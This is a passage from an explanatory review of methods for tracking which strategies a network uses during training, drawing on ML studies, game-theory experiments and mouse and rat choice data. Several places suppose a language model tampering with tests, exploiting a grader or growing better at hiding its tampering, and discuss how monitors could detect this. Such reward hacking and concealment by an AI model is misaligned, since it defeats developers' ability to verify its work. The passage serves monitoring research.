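The distance d is either Euclidean distance or a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The result is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M. If the network's predictions are an exact mixture of the two, the Euclidean version equals the weight on M, as in the urn example.

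Relative distance can mislead when neither predictor fits, because a network equally far from both gets 0.5 however far away it is. Early in training on linear regression, the network sometimes gave the same output for every input, which could push relative distance below 0 or above 1. The researchers clipped such values to 0 or 1. They also reported the absolute distances, which are needed to tell a mixture from a poor fit.

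In all three tasks, networks trained on few cases came to resemble M, and those trained on many came to resemble G. Networks trained on an intermediate number first resembled G, then gradually moved toward M as training continued.

### Why memorization can come later

Wurgaft and colleagues use a tradeoff between loss and complexity to explain why a network would generalize first even when memorizing gives a lower loss on the training data. They model training as statistical inference over two hypotheses, which starts with a preference for the simpler one and shifts to the other as evidence accumulates.

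Each predictor's prior probability depends on how much information it needs. G needs only a general rule, but M also stores a description of every training case. To estimate the complexity K of each predictor, the researchers compressed its computer code and stored data with four standard programs and took the smallest file size. The prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β controls the strength of the network's bias toward simplicity. As the number of training cases grows, M's file gets larger and its prior probability falls.

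M has a lower loss on the training data, so each new batch adds slightly to the evidence for it. If an ideal statistician used every example fully, this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, N. Neural networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of N. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore assume that the evidence grows as N^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

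Combining the two gives the log odds of M against G:

η(N, D) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)

ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's, γ sets the scale of the evidence, and ΔK is the complexity penalty, ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β). The weight on M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the remaining weight is on G. The network generalizes when N is small because the penalty is larger than the first term, but as N grows, the first term eventually exceeds the penalty and the network memorizes.

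As an illustration, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02 and ΔK = 10:

| Training steps | Evidence for M | Log odds | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| 160,000 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 250,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 360,000 | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

M's advantage in loss is the same throughout, but its weight is negligible at first and changes fastest in the middle. In this example, the weight passes 0.02 at about 93,000 steps, so a monitor that can detect a weight this small would give more than 150,000 steps of warning before M became the majority strategy.

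Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorization overtakes generalization:

N* = [ ΔK(D) / (γ · ΔL(D)) ]^(1/(1−α))

More training cases increase ΔK, because M has more to store. They can also reduce ΔL, because M's predictions become similar to G's once it stores enough cases. If ΔK doubled and ΔL halved in the example, N* would rise sixteenfold, to 4 million steps. Memorization might therefore never appear in a training run of practical length.

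The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using the same three values for all checkpoints in 11 training runs, and didn't use the network's internal weights. By their count, Park and colleagues' method would need more than 900 fitted mixture weights for the same grid of runs and checkpoints. They fitted the formula on 80% of the combinations of training length and diversity and tested it on the rest, repeating the analysis for 72 combinations of task and settings. The predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for linear regression and agreed with 92% of the outputs in classification. For the urn task, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The predicted weights on M had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with the relative distances, which the researchers hadn't used in the fit.

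This is strong evidence for the formula within the range of conditions Wurgaft and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence that it can forecast the rest of a run from its beginning, as an early warning would require. They also trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, and these longer runs give some idea of how well the formula extrapolates. The time to memorization grew faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicted, but in both runs the network moved toward memorization more slowly than predicted.

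The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network well. The researchers applied it only once a blend of M and G was close to the network's outputs. A monitor would likewise need to check the fit before trusting the weights.

### Do changes in behavior match changes inside the network?

Park and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that their networks stored the training chains internally. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied networks trained on the same task in much more detail. They compared each network's behavior with the four candidates on both training chains and new ones, then traced how information moved between its layers.

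The researchers found a different circuit for each strategy. In pair inference, the first attention layer records which state came before each position. The second layer finds earlier appearances of the current state and identifies what followed them. This circuit is known as an induction head. In pair retrieval, the first layer also records the preceding states, but the second averages information from the whole sequence into a single list of numbers, called a task vector. A later part of the network uses this vector to produce the right transition probabilities. The measured attention patterns in each layer changed at the same points in training as the behavior did.

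Gibson and colleagues also tested whether the task vector caused the predictions. They gave the network a sequence from one chain but replaced its task vector with one from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted according to the second chain's transition table.

In these networks, the behavioral phases corresponded to different mechanisms, but that isn't guaranteed. When the researchers forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position, the network could no longer form an induction head. It still went through all four phases, including pair inference, if it was also wide enough for the task vector to hold a whole transition table. A behavioral fit could give pair inference the same weight in the original and modified networks, even though they produced it in different ways.

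The internal analysis also helps explain when memorization returns. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below about 94 chains, the network memorized without using pair inference. Between about 94 and 7,000, it used pair inference first and memorized later. Above about 7,000, it would probably never have memorized. They estimated this upper threshold by extrapolating from how long memorization took with fewer chains. A second method gave about 5,000.

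The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms first. When the researchers made the induction head form more slowly, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many transition tables the network can store and retrieve.

Near the lower threshold, chance also played a large part. Among 64 runs that all used 94 chains and differed only in their random starting points, some networks soon learned pair inference, while others hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula depends only on the training length and the data, so it would predict the same weight for all of these runs. They didn't test it on this task, but the variation is a good reason to measure the weights in each run even when a formula has worked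 well on similar runs.

### Why these tasks are favorable

The researchers in all three studies knew how the training data was generated, so they could work out what good strategies would look like and write them as exact formulas. A developer has no comparable way to list the strategies that a language model might learn, and omitting one can distort the weights that the fit assigns to the others.

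They could also see the network's full output, since one pass through the network gives the exact probability of each of the Markov chain's 10 possible next states. If the mixture is accurate, a single sequence on which two candidates disagree is enough to determine the weight between them. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so a developer usually has to sample some of them, which adds error to the estimate.

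The networks also learned by predicting the next item in data that didn't depend on their own behavior. This kind of training rewards accurate prediction, so the researchers could work out in advance that retrieving the right chain would give the lowest training loss. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own rollouts, so once it starts tampering with tests, for example, it produces more rollouts in which tampering earns a reward. The formula for loss and complexity doesn't include this feedback, and none of the three studies tested it.

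### First attempts with language models

Park and colleagues briefly tested Llama 3.1 language models on their sequences without further training. The models predicted more accurately than single-state inference but less accurately than pair inference, and larger models did better. The models may have mixed the two strategies, but a noisy version of pair inference could produce the same accuracy. Fitting a weight for each strategy might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers left that for later work.

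Another approach is to have an algorithm find the strategies instead of listing them by hand. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) splits a trained model into a router, which picks a strategy for each problem, and a generator, which writes a response using that strategy. However, many different splits give exactly the same responses. Suppose a model answers honestly half the time and cheats half the time. It could be an equal mixture of an honest strategy and a cheating one, or of a wordy strategy and a terse one that each cheat half the time. Or the generator could ignore the router and behave as the original model did.

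In Altabaa and Lafferty's experiments, standard training methods led to this last outcome. They got better results by putting more weight on tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, since these often determine which strategy a response follows. On tasks such as sorting lists and finding paths through a grid, their method found strategies that matched known ones, although it had no strategy labels during training. But these were controlled tasks with recognizable ways to solve them, and the method splits one fixed model at a time. To follow a training run, a developer would have to repeat the process at each checkpoint and match the strategies across checkpoints.

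*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) is the closest large-scale counterpart to the studies of memorization, though it uses fixed diagnostic prompts instead of a fitted mixture. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers release its training data and intermediate checkpoints. In one test, the prompt contained simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model would answer 4 if it continued the pattern and 8 if it did the arithmetic. Another test swapped the positive and negative labels on movie reviews to see whether the model would follow the examples in the prompt or the meanings it had memorized.

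The results were much less orderly than in the small networks. On a set of prompts like the arithmetic example, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout training. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two possible answers directly, so errors in extracting answers from the model's text couldn't explain the swings. Those probabilities also changed sharply, so the swings weren't small changes around a cutoff. A single extra training step barely affected the behavior, which suggests that each checkpoint reflected a fairly stable state.

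A developer who had saved only the first and last of these three checkpoints would have seen no change. Tests that add up evidence over several checkpoints would also be poor at detecting a strategy that takes over and disappears so quickly, unless the checkpoints were close together.

Model size also affected the small networks and OLMo 3 differently. Park and colleagues found that, with total computation held constant, wider networks memorized more readily. In OLMo 3, the larger models were more likely to follow the examples in the prompt, while the smaller ones often kept to memorized associations. The small networks are therefore a risky basis for predicting which way a larger language model will shift.

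The swings also differed between datasets. A checkpoint that relied on memorized associations for one set of reviews often didn't for another. Correlations between datasets in the same test were usually low, though higher in larger models, so a weight fitted on one dataset would be a poor guide to the model's behavior on another.

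## What has fitting strategy mixtures to people and animals taught?

Economists and psychologists fitted strategies to behavior long before anyone tried it with language models. They too could see what a person or animal chose but not the rule behind the choice. Their subjects also learned during the experiments, so a strategy that fitted the early choices might not fit the later ones.

### Strategies in a repeated game

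In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same pair plays many rounds, each player can react to the other's earlier choices, so a huge number of strategies are possible. Researchers usually estimate how common each strategy is with the strategy frequency estimation method, which *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) traces to work published in 2011 by the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette.

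Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 people play the repeated game under six combinations of the payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. Finite data can't single out one strategy from an infinite number, so they limited the list to six:

- Always Defect.
- Always Cooperate.
- Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game.
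- Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which cooperates first and afterwards cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the last round.
- A strategy that answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then goes back to cooperating.

People make mistakes, so the method includes an error term. In each round, a player does what the strategy prescribes with probability c and the opposite with probability 1 − c. If m_ik of player i's n_i choices match strategy k, the likelihood of all that player's choices is

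L_i = Σ_k w_k · c^(m_ik) · (1 − c)^(n_i − m_ik)

The fit finds the weights and the value of c that make everyone's choices most probable. It assumes each player keeps one strategy throughout, so the weights are shares of players, not of choices.

In an invented example, the opponent cooperates, defects and then cooperates three times. The player cooperates twice, defects once and cooperates twice more. With c = 0.9, four of the strategies compare as follows (C is cooperate, D is defect):

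| Strategy | Prescribed choices | Matches | Probability of the player's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.59 |
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim | C C D D D | 3 | 0.0073 |
| Always Defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.00009 |

Tit for Tat explains the choices nine times as well as Always Cooperate, but only because the opponent defected once. The first three strategies in the table prescribe the same choices against an opponent who always cooperates, so the defection helps tell them apart, as a diagnostic prompt would.

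Players changed their behavior a lot at first. In the version of the game least favorable to cooperation, the share who cooperated in the first round of a game fell from 29% to 5.5%. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore fitted strategies only to games that began after players had played 110 rounds. In the least favorable version, they estimated that 92% of players used Always Defect and 8% used Tit for Tat. In the most favorable version, the estimates were 56% for Tit for Tat, 24% for the two-round punishment, 12% for Grim, 8% for Always Cooperate and zero for Always Defect. The fitted error terms imply that players followed their strategies in about 86% to 97% of rounds.

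The fall in Always Defect's share from 92% to zero is far too large to be noise. The split among the cooperative strategies is much less certain. The standard error for Tit for Tat in the most favorable version was 18.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 20% to 92%.

The estimates also depend on the list of candidate strategies. For one version of this experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated in 2012 that 55% of players used Tit for Tat. In 2015, Breitmoser analyzed the same players' choices and estimated that 90% used Semi-Grim, which tends to cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after mutual defection, and otherwise picks more or less at random.

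Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had players specify their strategies directly, including any randomness. Most players randomized, but over time they did so less and moved toward Tit for Tat, Grim and Always Defect. So the best list of candidate strategies for beginners may not be the best for experienced players, which is a problem for using one list throughout a training run.

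A longer list of candidate strategies doesn't necessarily help. *Playing Against the Machine* kept its list short because, with only a few rounds per player, a long list could overfit and the data might not determine the weights. The short list still showed a large difference between people who could communicate with an AI opponent only before the game and people who could communicate with it repeatedly. Grim had a weight of 55.6% in the first group and was 43.2 points lower in the second, where Always Cooperate reached 40.1%.

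Another option is to include a category for behavior that matches none of the listed strategies. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* includes a "contaminant" category alongside three named strategies. Without such a category, people who follow none of the listed strategies still add to the weight of whichever one fits them best.

People who read the choices themselves have a similar problem. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants inferred players' strategies from game histories designed to tell those strategies apart. They identified several kinds of strategy, but when a history fitted more than one equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. A developer reading ambiguous rollouts may also favor one strategy over others that fit equally well.

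Researchers have also used the method on language models. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) scored how closely the models' play in the prisoner's dilemma matched each classic strategy. Those scores don't have to sum to one, so they measure resemblance and aren't mixture weights.

### Inferring the strategies from the data

Researchers can also estimate the strategies instead of listing them in advance. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 37 mice that had learned to turn a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. Trained mice still get some easy trials wrong. The standard explanation is itself a mixture, in which the mouse ignores the pattern with a fixed probability on every trial, whatever it did on the trial before. Psychologists use the term "lapses" for the trials on which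 the mouse ignores the pattern.

Ashwood and colleagues used a hidden Markov model instead. It assumes that the mouse is always in one of K states, which nobody can observe directly, and that each state has its own rule for choosing:

P(state k now | state j on the previous trial) = A_jk

P(turn right | inputs x, state k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·v_k))

The inputs x are the pattern's side and contrast, a constant that captures any bias, the previous choice, and whether that choice earned a reward. The coefficients v_k set how much each input matters in state k. Ashwood and colleagues estimated these coefficients and the switching probabilities A_jk by expectation-maximization. Because the strategies aren't fixed in advance, this procedure can get stuck at a local maximum, so they ran it from 20 starting points on the pooled data and kept the best result.

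In the three-state model, most mice had an "engaged" state, in which they relied on the pattern, and two biased states, in which they favored the left or the right. One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% while engaged and about 60% while biased. The states also lasted for many trials. A state with a 0.96 chance of continuing after each trial lasts 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25, trials on average. The median across mice was 24 trials for the engaged state and 12 or 13 for the biased ones. Under the standard model with a lapse rate of 20%, lapses would last 1.25 trials on average.

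Both models can produce the same plot of choices against contrast, so averages can't show that the errors come in runs. Such runs could matter in a language model's long rollouts, where an agent might work honestly for many steps and then start tampering with the tests. Separate rollouts from one checkpoint don't form a sequence, so the simpler mixture suits them better.

To choose the number of states, Ashwood and colleagues fitted models to 80% of the sessions and tested their predictions on the other 20%, because extra states can always improve the fit to the first group but can make predictions on new sessions worse. For the mouse above, the three-state model beat the lapse model by 0.09 bits per trial on held-out data. Over 900 trials, that difference makes the data 2^81, or about 2 × 10^24, times as probable under the three-state model.

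The number of states is partly a choice about how much detail to keep. Models with four or five states predicted held-out data slightly better than the three-state model, but the researchers chose three because the result was simpler to interpret. The fourth state mostly split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases. The researchers used four states in a second mouse task, and two was the best number for most people in a human task.

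Inferred states have no fixed labels, so state 1 in one mouse might correspond to state 3 in another. Ashwood and colleagues kept the labels consistent by fitting one model to all the mice together and using it as the starting point for each individual fit. A developer could probably keep strategy labels consistent across checkpoints the same way.

Response times, which weren't part of the fit, also differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, and the slowest responses came from the biased states. This is some evidence that the states are more than a convenient summary of the choices.

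Those mice had already learned the task. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* follows 134 mice while they learned it, over an average of about 14,800 trials each, using a model that doesn't fix the number of states in advance. Almost all the mice went through a small number of stages, but the stages varied greatly in length between animals. This is the closest parallel in animals to following a language model through training, and it suggests that knowing the usual order of stages may not help much to predict when the next one will start.

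### Recovering known strategies from simulated data

Before trusting a fit, researchers in these fields often simulate data from known strategies and check whether the fit recovers them. Ashwood and colleagues simulated five sets of 3,240 trials from a three-state model, and in all five, a model with three states best predicted held-out data. Researchers can also use these simulations to judge how much data they need. The states in the second mouse task were less distinct and took more trials to recover, so Ashwood and colleagues simulated 12,000 trials and excluded mice with fewer.

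They also simulated mice that lapsed at random. The lapse model predicted held-out data best in all five simulations, which is good evidence that the method doesn't just find long-lasting states in whatever data it is given.

A third test addressed the possibility that a mouse might drift slowly between more and less engaged, which a model with separate states would split into artificial pieces. Ashwood and colleagues compared their model with one whose coefficients drift from trial to trial, and the model with separate states predicted better for all 37 mice. The same comparison correctly favored separate states on data simulated that way, but was roughly a tie on data simulated with drift. The clear win on the real data is therefore hard to explain by drift of the kind they simulated, though a tie would have been difficult to interpret. A developer who wants to know whether a strategy appeared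 suddenly or gradually would need to run the same two simulations.

Simulations can also show where the best available model falls short. The real mice made 6,111 runs of more than five identical choices. Only 15 of 100 simulations from the three-state model had that many, though none from two versions of the lapse model did.

### Following a strategy from trial to trial

A hidden Markov model needs thousands of trials. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects' strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, use a much simpler method that updates after every choice. For each listed strategy, they record whether the latest choice was consistent with it (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and keep two running totals:

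s_t = γ · s_(t−1) + x_t

f_t = γ · f_(t−1) + (1 − x_t)

Here γ controls how quickly old evidence fades. The probability that the subject is using the strategy has a Beta(α₀ + s_t, β₀ + f_t) distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions, where α₀ and β₀ describe the starting belief. If every probability is equally likely at the start, the best estimate is s_t/(s_t + f_t), the share of choices consistent with the strategy, weighted toward recent ones. Maggi and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.9, so a choice made ten trials ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

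Suppose a rat turns right 100 times and then always turns left. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for "go right" is 0.9^m after m left turns. After the seventh left turn, it is 0.48 and the estimate for "go left" is 0.52. With γ = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian updating, the rat would have to turn left 101 times before the estimate for "go left" was the higher one.

Maggi and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that changed strategy every 100 trials. Ordinary updating detected none of the changes. With γ at about 0.9 or a little lower, the method detected each change within ten trials and identified the right strategy on more than 88% of trials.

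Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. If a subject uses a strategy on a random half of trials, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.11 with γ = 0.9 and 0.29 with γ = 0.5. So researchers can realistically detect a complete switch within ten trials, but a developer looking for a slow rise in a strategy's use would still need large batches of rollouts.

The method estimates each strategy's probability separately, so the probabilities don't sum to one and aren't mixture weights. When the simulated agent changed sides only after a loss, the strategy of changing sides every time still got a probability of about 0.75, because both strategies change sides after every loss. But separate estimates can help show when the list of strategies is incomplete. In a task with two options, if none of the exploratory strategies on the list gets above 0.5, the true one is probably missing.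 Mixture weights can't show this without a separate check of the fit.

The researchers also reanalyzed data from 28 rats that had learned which of two levers to press. In the original experiment, a rule counted as learned after ten correct choices in a row. Maggi and colleagues instead dated learning to the first trial after which the estimated probability of the correct strategy stayed above 0.5 until the end of the session. This put learning an average of 30 trials earlier for the first rule but made little difference for the second.

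Nobody can know that a probability will stay above 0.5 until the session is over, so the 30-trial gain doesn't amount to 30 trials of warning. Much of the gain also came from using a looser criterion. When the researchers used stricter criteria that accounted for uncertainty, they no longer found learning markedly earlier than the original experiment had.

Strategies other than the correct one gave a more promising sign. Before the rats learned a rule, they were already likely to change their choice after a loss based on the feature the rule depended on, such as which lever was lit. The equivalent in language models might be an agent that starts to inspect its test files before it learns to alter them.

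### Letting a program search for the strategies

Lists of strategies usually come from theories about people, which may not suit language models. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, 2026) therefore used an automated search to find descriptions of how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. They had data from 411 people who each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots, and they collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models under similar conditions.

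The search used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite short Python programs and keeps the better ones. Each program predicts the player's next move from the game so far. Its score depends on how well it predicts held-out games and how easy its code is to understand. Wang and colleagues then picked the simplest program whose held-out likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. Random guessing gives a likelihood of 1/3.

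The best programs predicted all five groups of players better than a model from behavioral economics did, and at least as well as a neural network, which is flexible but hard to interpret. Most of the programs had a similar structure. They learned the value of each move and predicted what the opponent would do. The program for humans tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also took the opponent's previous move into account, and the one for GPT 5.1 used even more of the history. This difference would help explain why these three models beat the bots more often than people did.

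To see how similar the players were, the researchers refitted each program's parameters to the other players' data. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as those of the model they were written for. The program for people was significantly worse at predicting the language models' choices, and the language models' programs were worse at predicting people's. A list of strategies written for people could therefore leave out what matters most in a language model.

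Wang and colleagues treat the programs only as hypotheses about how the players choose. Each one describes the average behavior of a fixed player and has no mixture weights. But a developer could fit one of these programs to an early checkpoint and apply it to later ones. If its predictions got worse, the model would probably have started doing something the program didn't cover.

### Sudden switches from gradual learning

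All of these methods depend on behavior changing early enough to be useful. *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) examines a case where behavior may not change early enough. In the study, 99 people and 99 small neural networks judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, without announcement, the color of the dots also began to predict the right answer. Color was much easier to use than motion when the motion was hard to see.

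Some people never noticed that color had become useful, while others improved abruptly after a delay. To decide what counted as abrupt, the researchers ran a control group of 20 people for whom color never became useful. They fitted a curve to each person's accuracy and used the steepest rise in the control group as the threshold. Of the 99 people in the main experiment, 49 exceeded it, and 39 of those later reported using color.

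The networks showed the same pattern, with delayed, sudden switches in only some cases, even though they learned by small, gradual updates throughout. Each input has a gate that multiplies its effect on the answer, and a penalty pushes the gates toward zero. While color is useless, its gate stays nearly closed. Once color becomes useful, the network can gradually learn what it means, but the nearly closed gate keeps that knowledge from affecting behavior. Random noise in the updates helps the gate open. The growth of the gate and the input's weight then speeds up because the two multiply each other.

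These networks are far simpler than language models, but they show that a strategy's weight can rise abruptly even when the training process is smooth. If a language model learned to exploit a grader this suddenly, the developer would get little warning from its rollouts, however many they sampled. The control group is easier to apply to language models. A developer could train a second model on the same tasks with the known loopholes closed, and use the largest rise in its estimated hacking weight to set the threshold for an alarm.

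## Does reinforcement learning shift a language model's mix of strategies measurably?

The easiest strategies to follow through reinforcement learning are harmless ones that leave an obvious mark on the response. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, created such a case with math problems. They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had read. Alongside general mathematical text, they included up to three sets of worked solutions, each with its own format:

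- TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, with code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary language.

The researchers labeled each response by searching it for the function name or the tags. They counted all other responses as ordinary language, so that category could include garbled answers. Otherwise the labels were nearly free of error, and each format's share of responses was also its mixture weight.

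The reinforcement learning used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only a correct final answer. Most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO was developed. The researchers measured the shares on the same test questions throughout. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so with one response to each, the standard error of a share is at most 1.4 percentage points.

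### Convergence on one format

A model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the training questions, about 120 batches of 64 questions each. Its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time.

The starting shares did not reliably predict which format the model would end up using. One model was trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. It began reinforcement learning with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's format became dominant within the first pass. When Zhao and colleagues used eight copies instead, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and its accuracy fell.

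In most runs, 150-million-parameter models converged on the format that was most accurate after pretraining. This pattern was less consistent in models with a billion parameters. The one that had seen all three formats converged on ordinary language, which had the smallest starting share and was initially less accurate than TinyGSM's format. The researchers suggest that the larger model was better able to solve problems in ordinary language. If so, a format's initial accuracy may matter less than how much that accuracy can improve.

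The shift also depended on the training method. GRPO led to one dominant format too, but less smoothly. In one run, ordinary language seemed to be becoming dominant until the model suddenly switched to TinyGSM's format, and accuracy dropped for a while. A forecast based on the early trend would have been wrong about the final format. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some ordinary-language answers under PPO but not under GRPO. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, produced a much smaller shift, probably because each round started again from the original model.

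Behavior can also keep changing after one format has taken over. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on TinyGSM alone and tracked smaller habits, such as copying the question into the code and using one style of quotation mark. These habits became more uniform as accuracy rose. Measuring only the format's share would not have revealed this change.

A strategy's rising share doesn't prove that the reward favored it, either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an unresolved dispute over why a Qwen math model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a clearer case, in which a toy policy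 had three correct answers and training concentrated probability on the one that was most likely at the start.

### When a share rises because of the prompts

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied two ways of solving arithmetic problems. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning goes through the operations in order, while backward reasoning undoes them from the end.

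Both methods can solve both kinds of problem, but each is much easier on one kind. Suppose the operations are "add 4, then double" and the result is 14. Backward reasoning means halving 14 and subtracting 4 to get 3, while forward reasoning means writing 2(x + 4) = 14 and solving for x. The real problems used a number system with only 11 elements and scrambled names, so the model couldn't rely on arithmetic it had already learned.

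The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,048 solutions that used either forward or backward reasoning, chosen at random regardless of the problem. They then trained it with GRPO on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and labeled its responses with a simple rule-based classifier. Within about 40 steps, the model had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation problems and backward reasoning for inversion problems. Its accuracy on the longer problems reached 96%, compared with 58% for models that had learned only forward reasoning and 51% for those that had learned only backward reasoning.

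Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the proportion of evaluation problems in the reinforcement learning data. In every case, the share of forward reasoning came to match that proportion. If the model starts by choosing at random and ends by always choosing the easier method, the shares are:

| Evaluation problems in training | Forward reasoning before | Forward reasoning after |
|---|---|---|
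| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the model would have stopped using forward reasoning on inversion problems. A developer would still see the overall share of forward reasoning rise from 50% to 90%, and might conclude that the model had developed a general preference for it. In the first row, the overall share stays the same, although the model's behavior has changed just as much.

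The same mistake is possible with unwanted behavior. If a coding model edits test files more often, it may be tampering more, or it may have learned which tasks call for new tests. The overall share of responses that edit test files can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the share separately for tasks that do and don't ask for new tests could.

This also limits what the experiments with solution formats show. Zhao and colleagues tracked the formats on grade-school word problems, which may all suit the same format. Their models might still have used other formats on other kinds of problems.

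A model can keep learning after its mix of strategies stabilizes. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy kept rising long after the model had settled on when to use each method, because the model got better at executing them. To separate the two effects, they ran reinforcement learning on short problems, like those used in fine-tuning. This improved the model's choice of method but not its skill at carrying the methods out, and accuracy on the longer problems rose only from 47% to 60%. Similarly, a model could become much better at hiding its tampering while the share of tampered responses stayed constant.

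### Strategies that were not there at the start

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during reinforcement learning, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small Transformer to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a string to a single target symbol. They limited responses to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

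The researchers knew all the rules, so they could classify every step exactly. At first, successful responses used mostly single-rule steps. Around iteration 5,000, the model began to use more shortcuts that combined several rules in sequence, and by about iteration 12,500 these were more common than single-rule steps. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

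This shift was slow enough to give a developer who was tracking the shortcuts plenty of warning, but a list of candidate strategies based on the starting model could easily have left them out. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it. These invalid shortcuts stayed rare under GRPO but became common when Abdulsalam and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful responses.

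### Strategy collapse

A model may also lose necessary strategies. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studied training runs in which accuracy rose and then abruptly collapsed. This happened with Qwen and Phi models on competition math problems, using GRPO, two related methods and two versions of GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. One collapsed model worked out the right answer to a physics question many times but kept reopening the problem instead of finishing.

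They didn't begin with a list of strategies. Instead, they grouped responses that training tends to reinforce together. For responses i and j to the same prompt, they define

K_ij = U_i · U_j

where U_i is the gradient of response i's log probability with respect to the model's parameters. If K_ij is positive, a small update that makes response j more likely also makes response i more likely. Two responses belong to the same strategy if K_ij is positive and both have nearly the same values of K with all the other responses examined.

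To test whether these groups would make sense to a person, Huang and colleagues had another language model label the solution methods in correct answers to math problems. K was substantially higher for pairs of answers that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods. The pairs with different methods were weakly or negatively related. This is reasonable evidence that the groups correspond to recognizable methods.

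The evidence that models collapse onto a single strategy is mostly theoretical. Huang and colleagues argue that nearly all of the probability moves to one strategy in far fewer training steps than there are tokens in a response. The limit on response length in their experiments ranged from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Their argument leaves some constants unknown, so it gives only the scale of the number of steps needed. Another part of their proof implies that the strategies' shares hardly change over those same steps. They take this conflict as the reason that accuracy has to collapse, but it could also mean that one of their approximations fails.

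They consider it impractical to track the shares directly during training, so they use a substitute called the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

MEI = ‖Σ_i v_i‖² / Σ_i ‖v_i‖²

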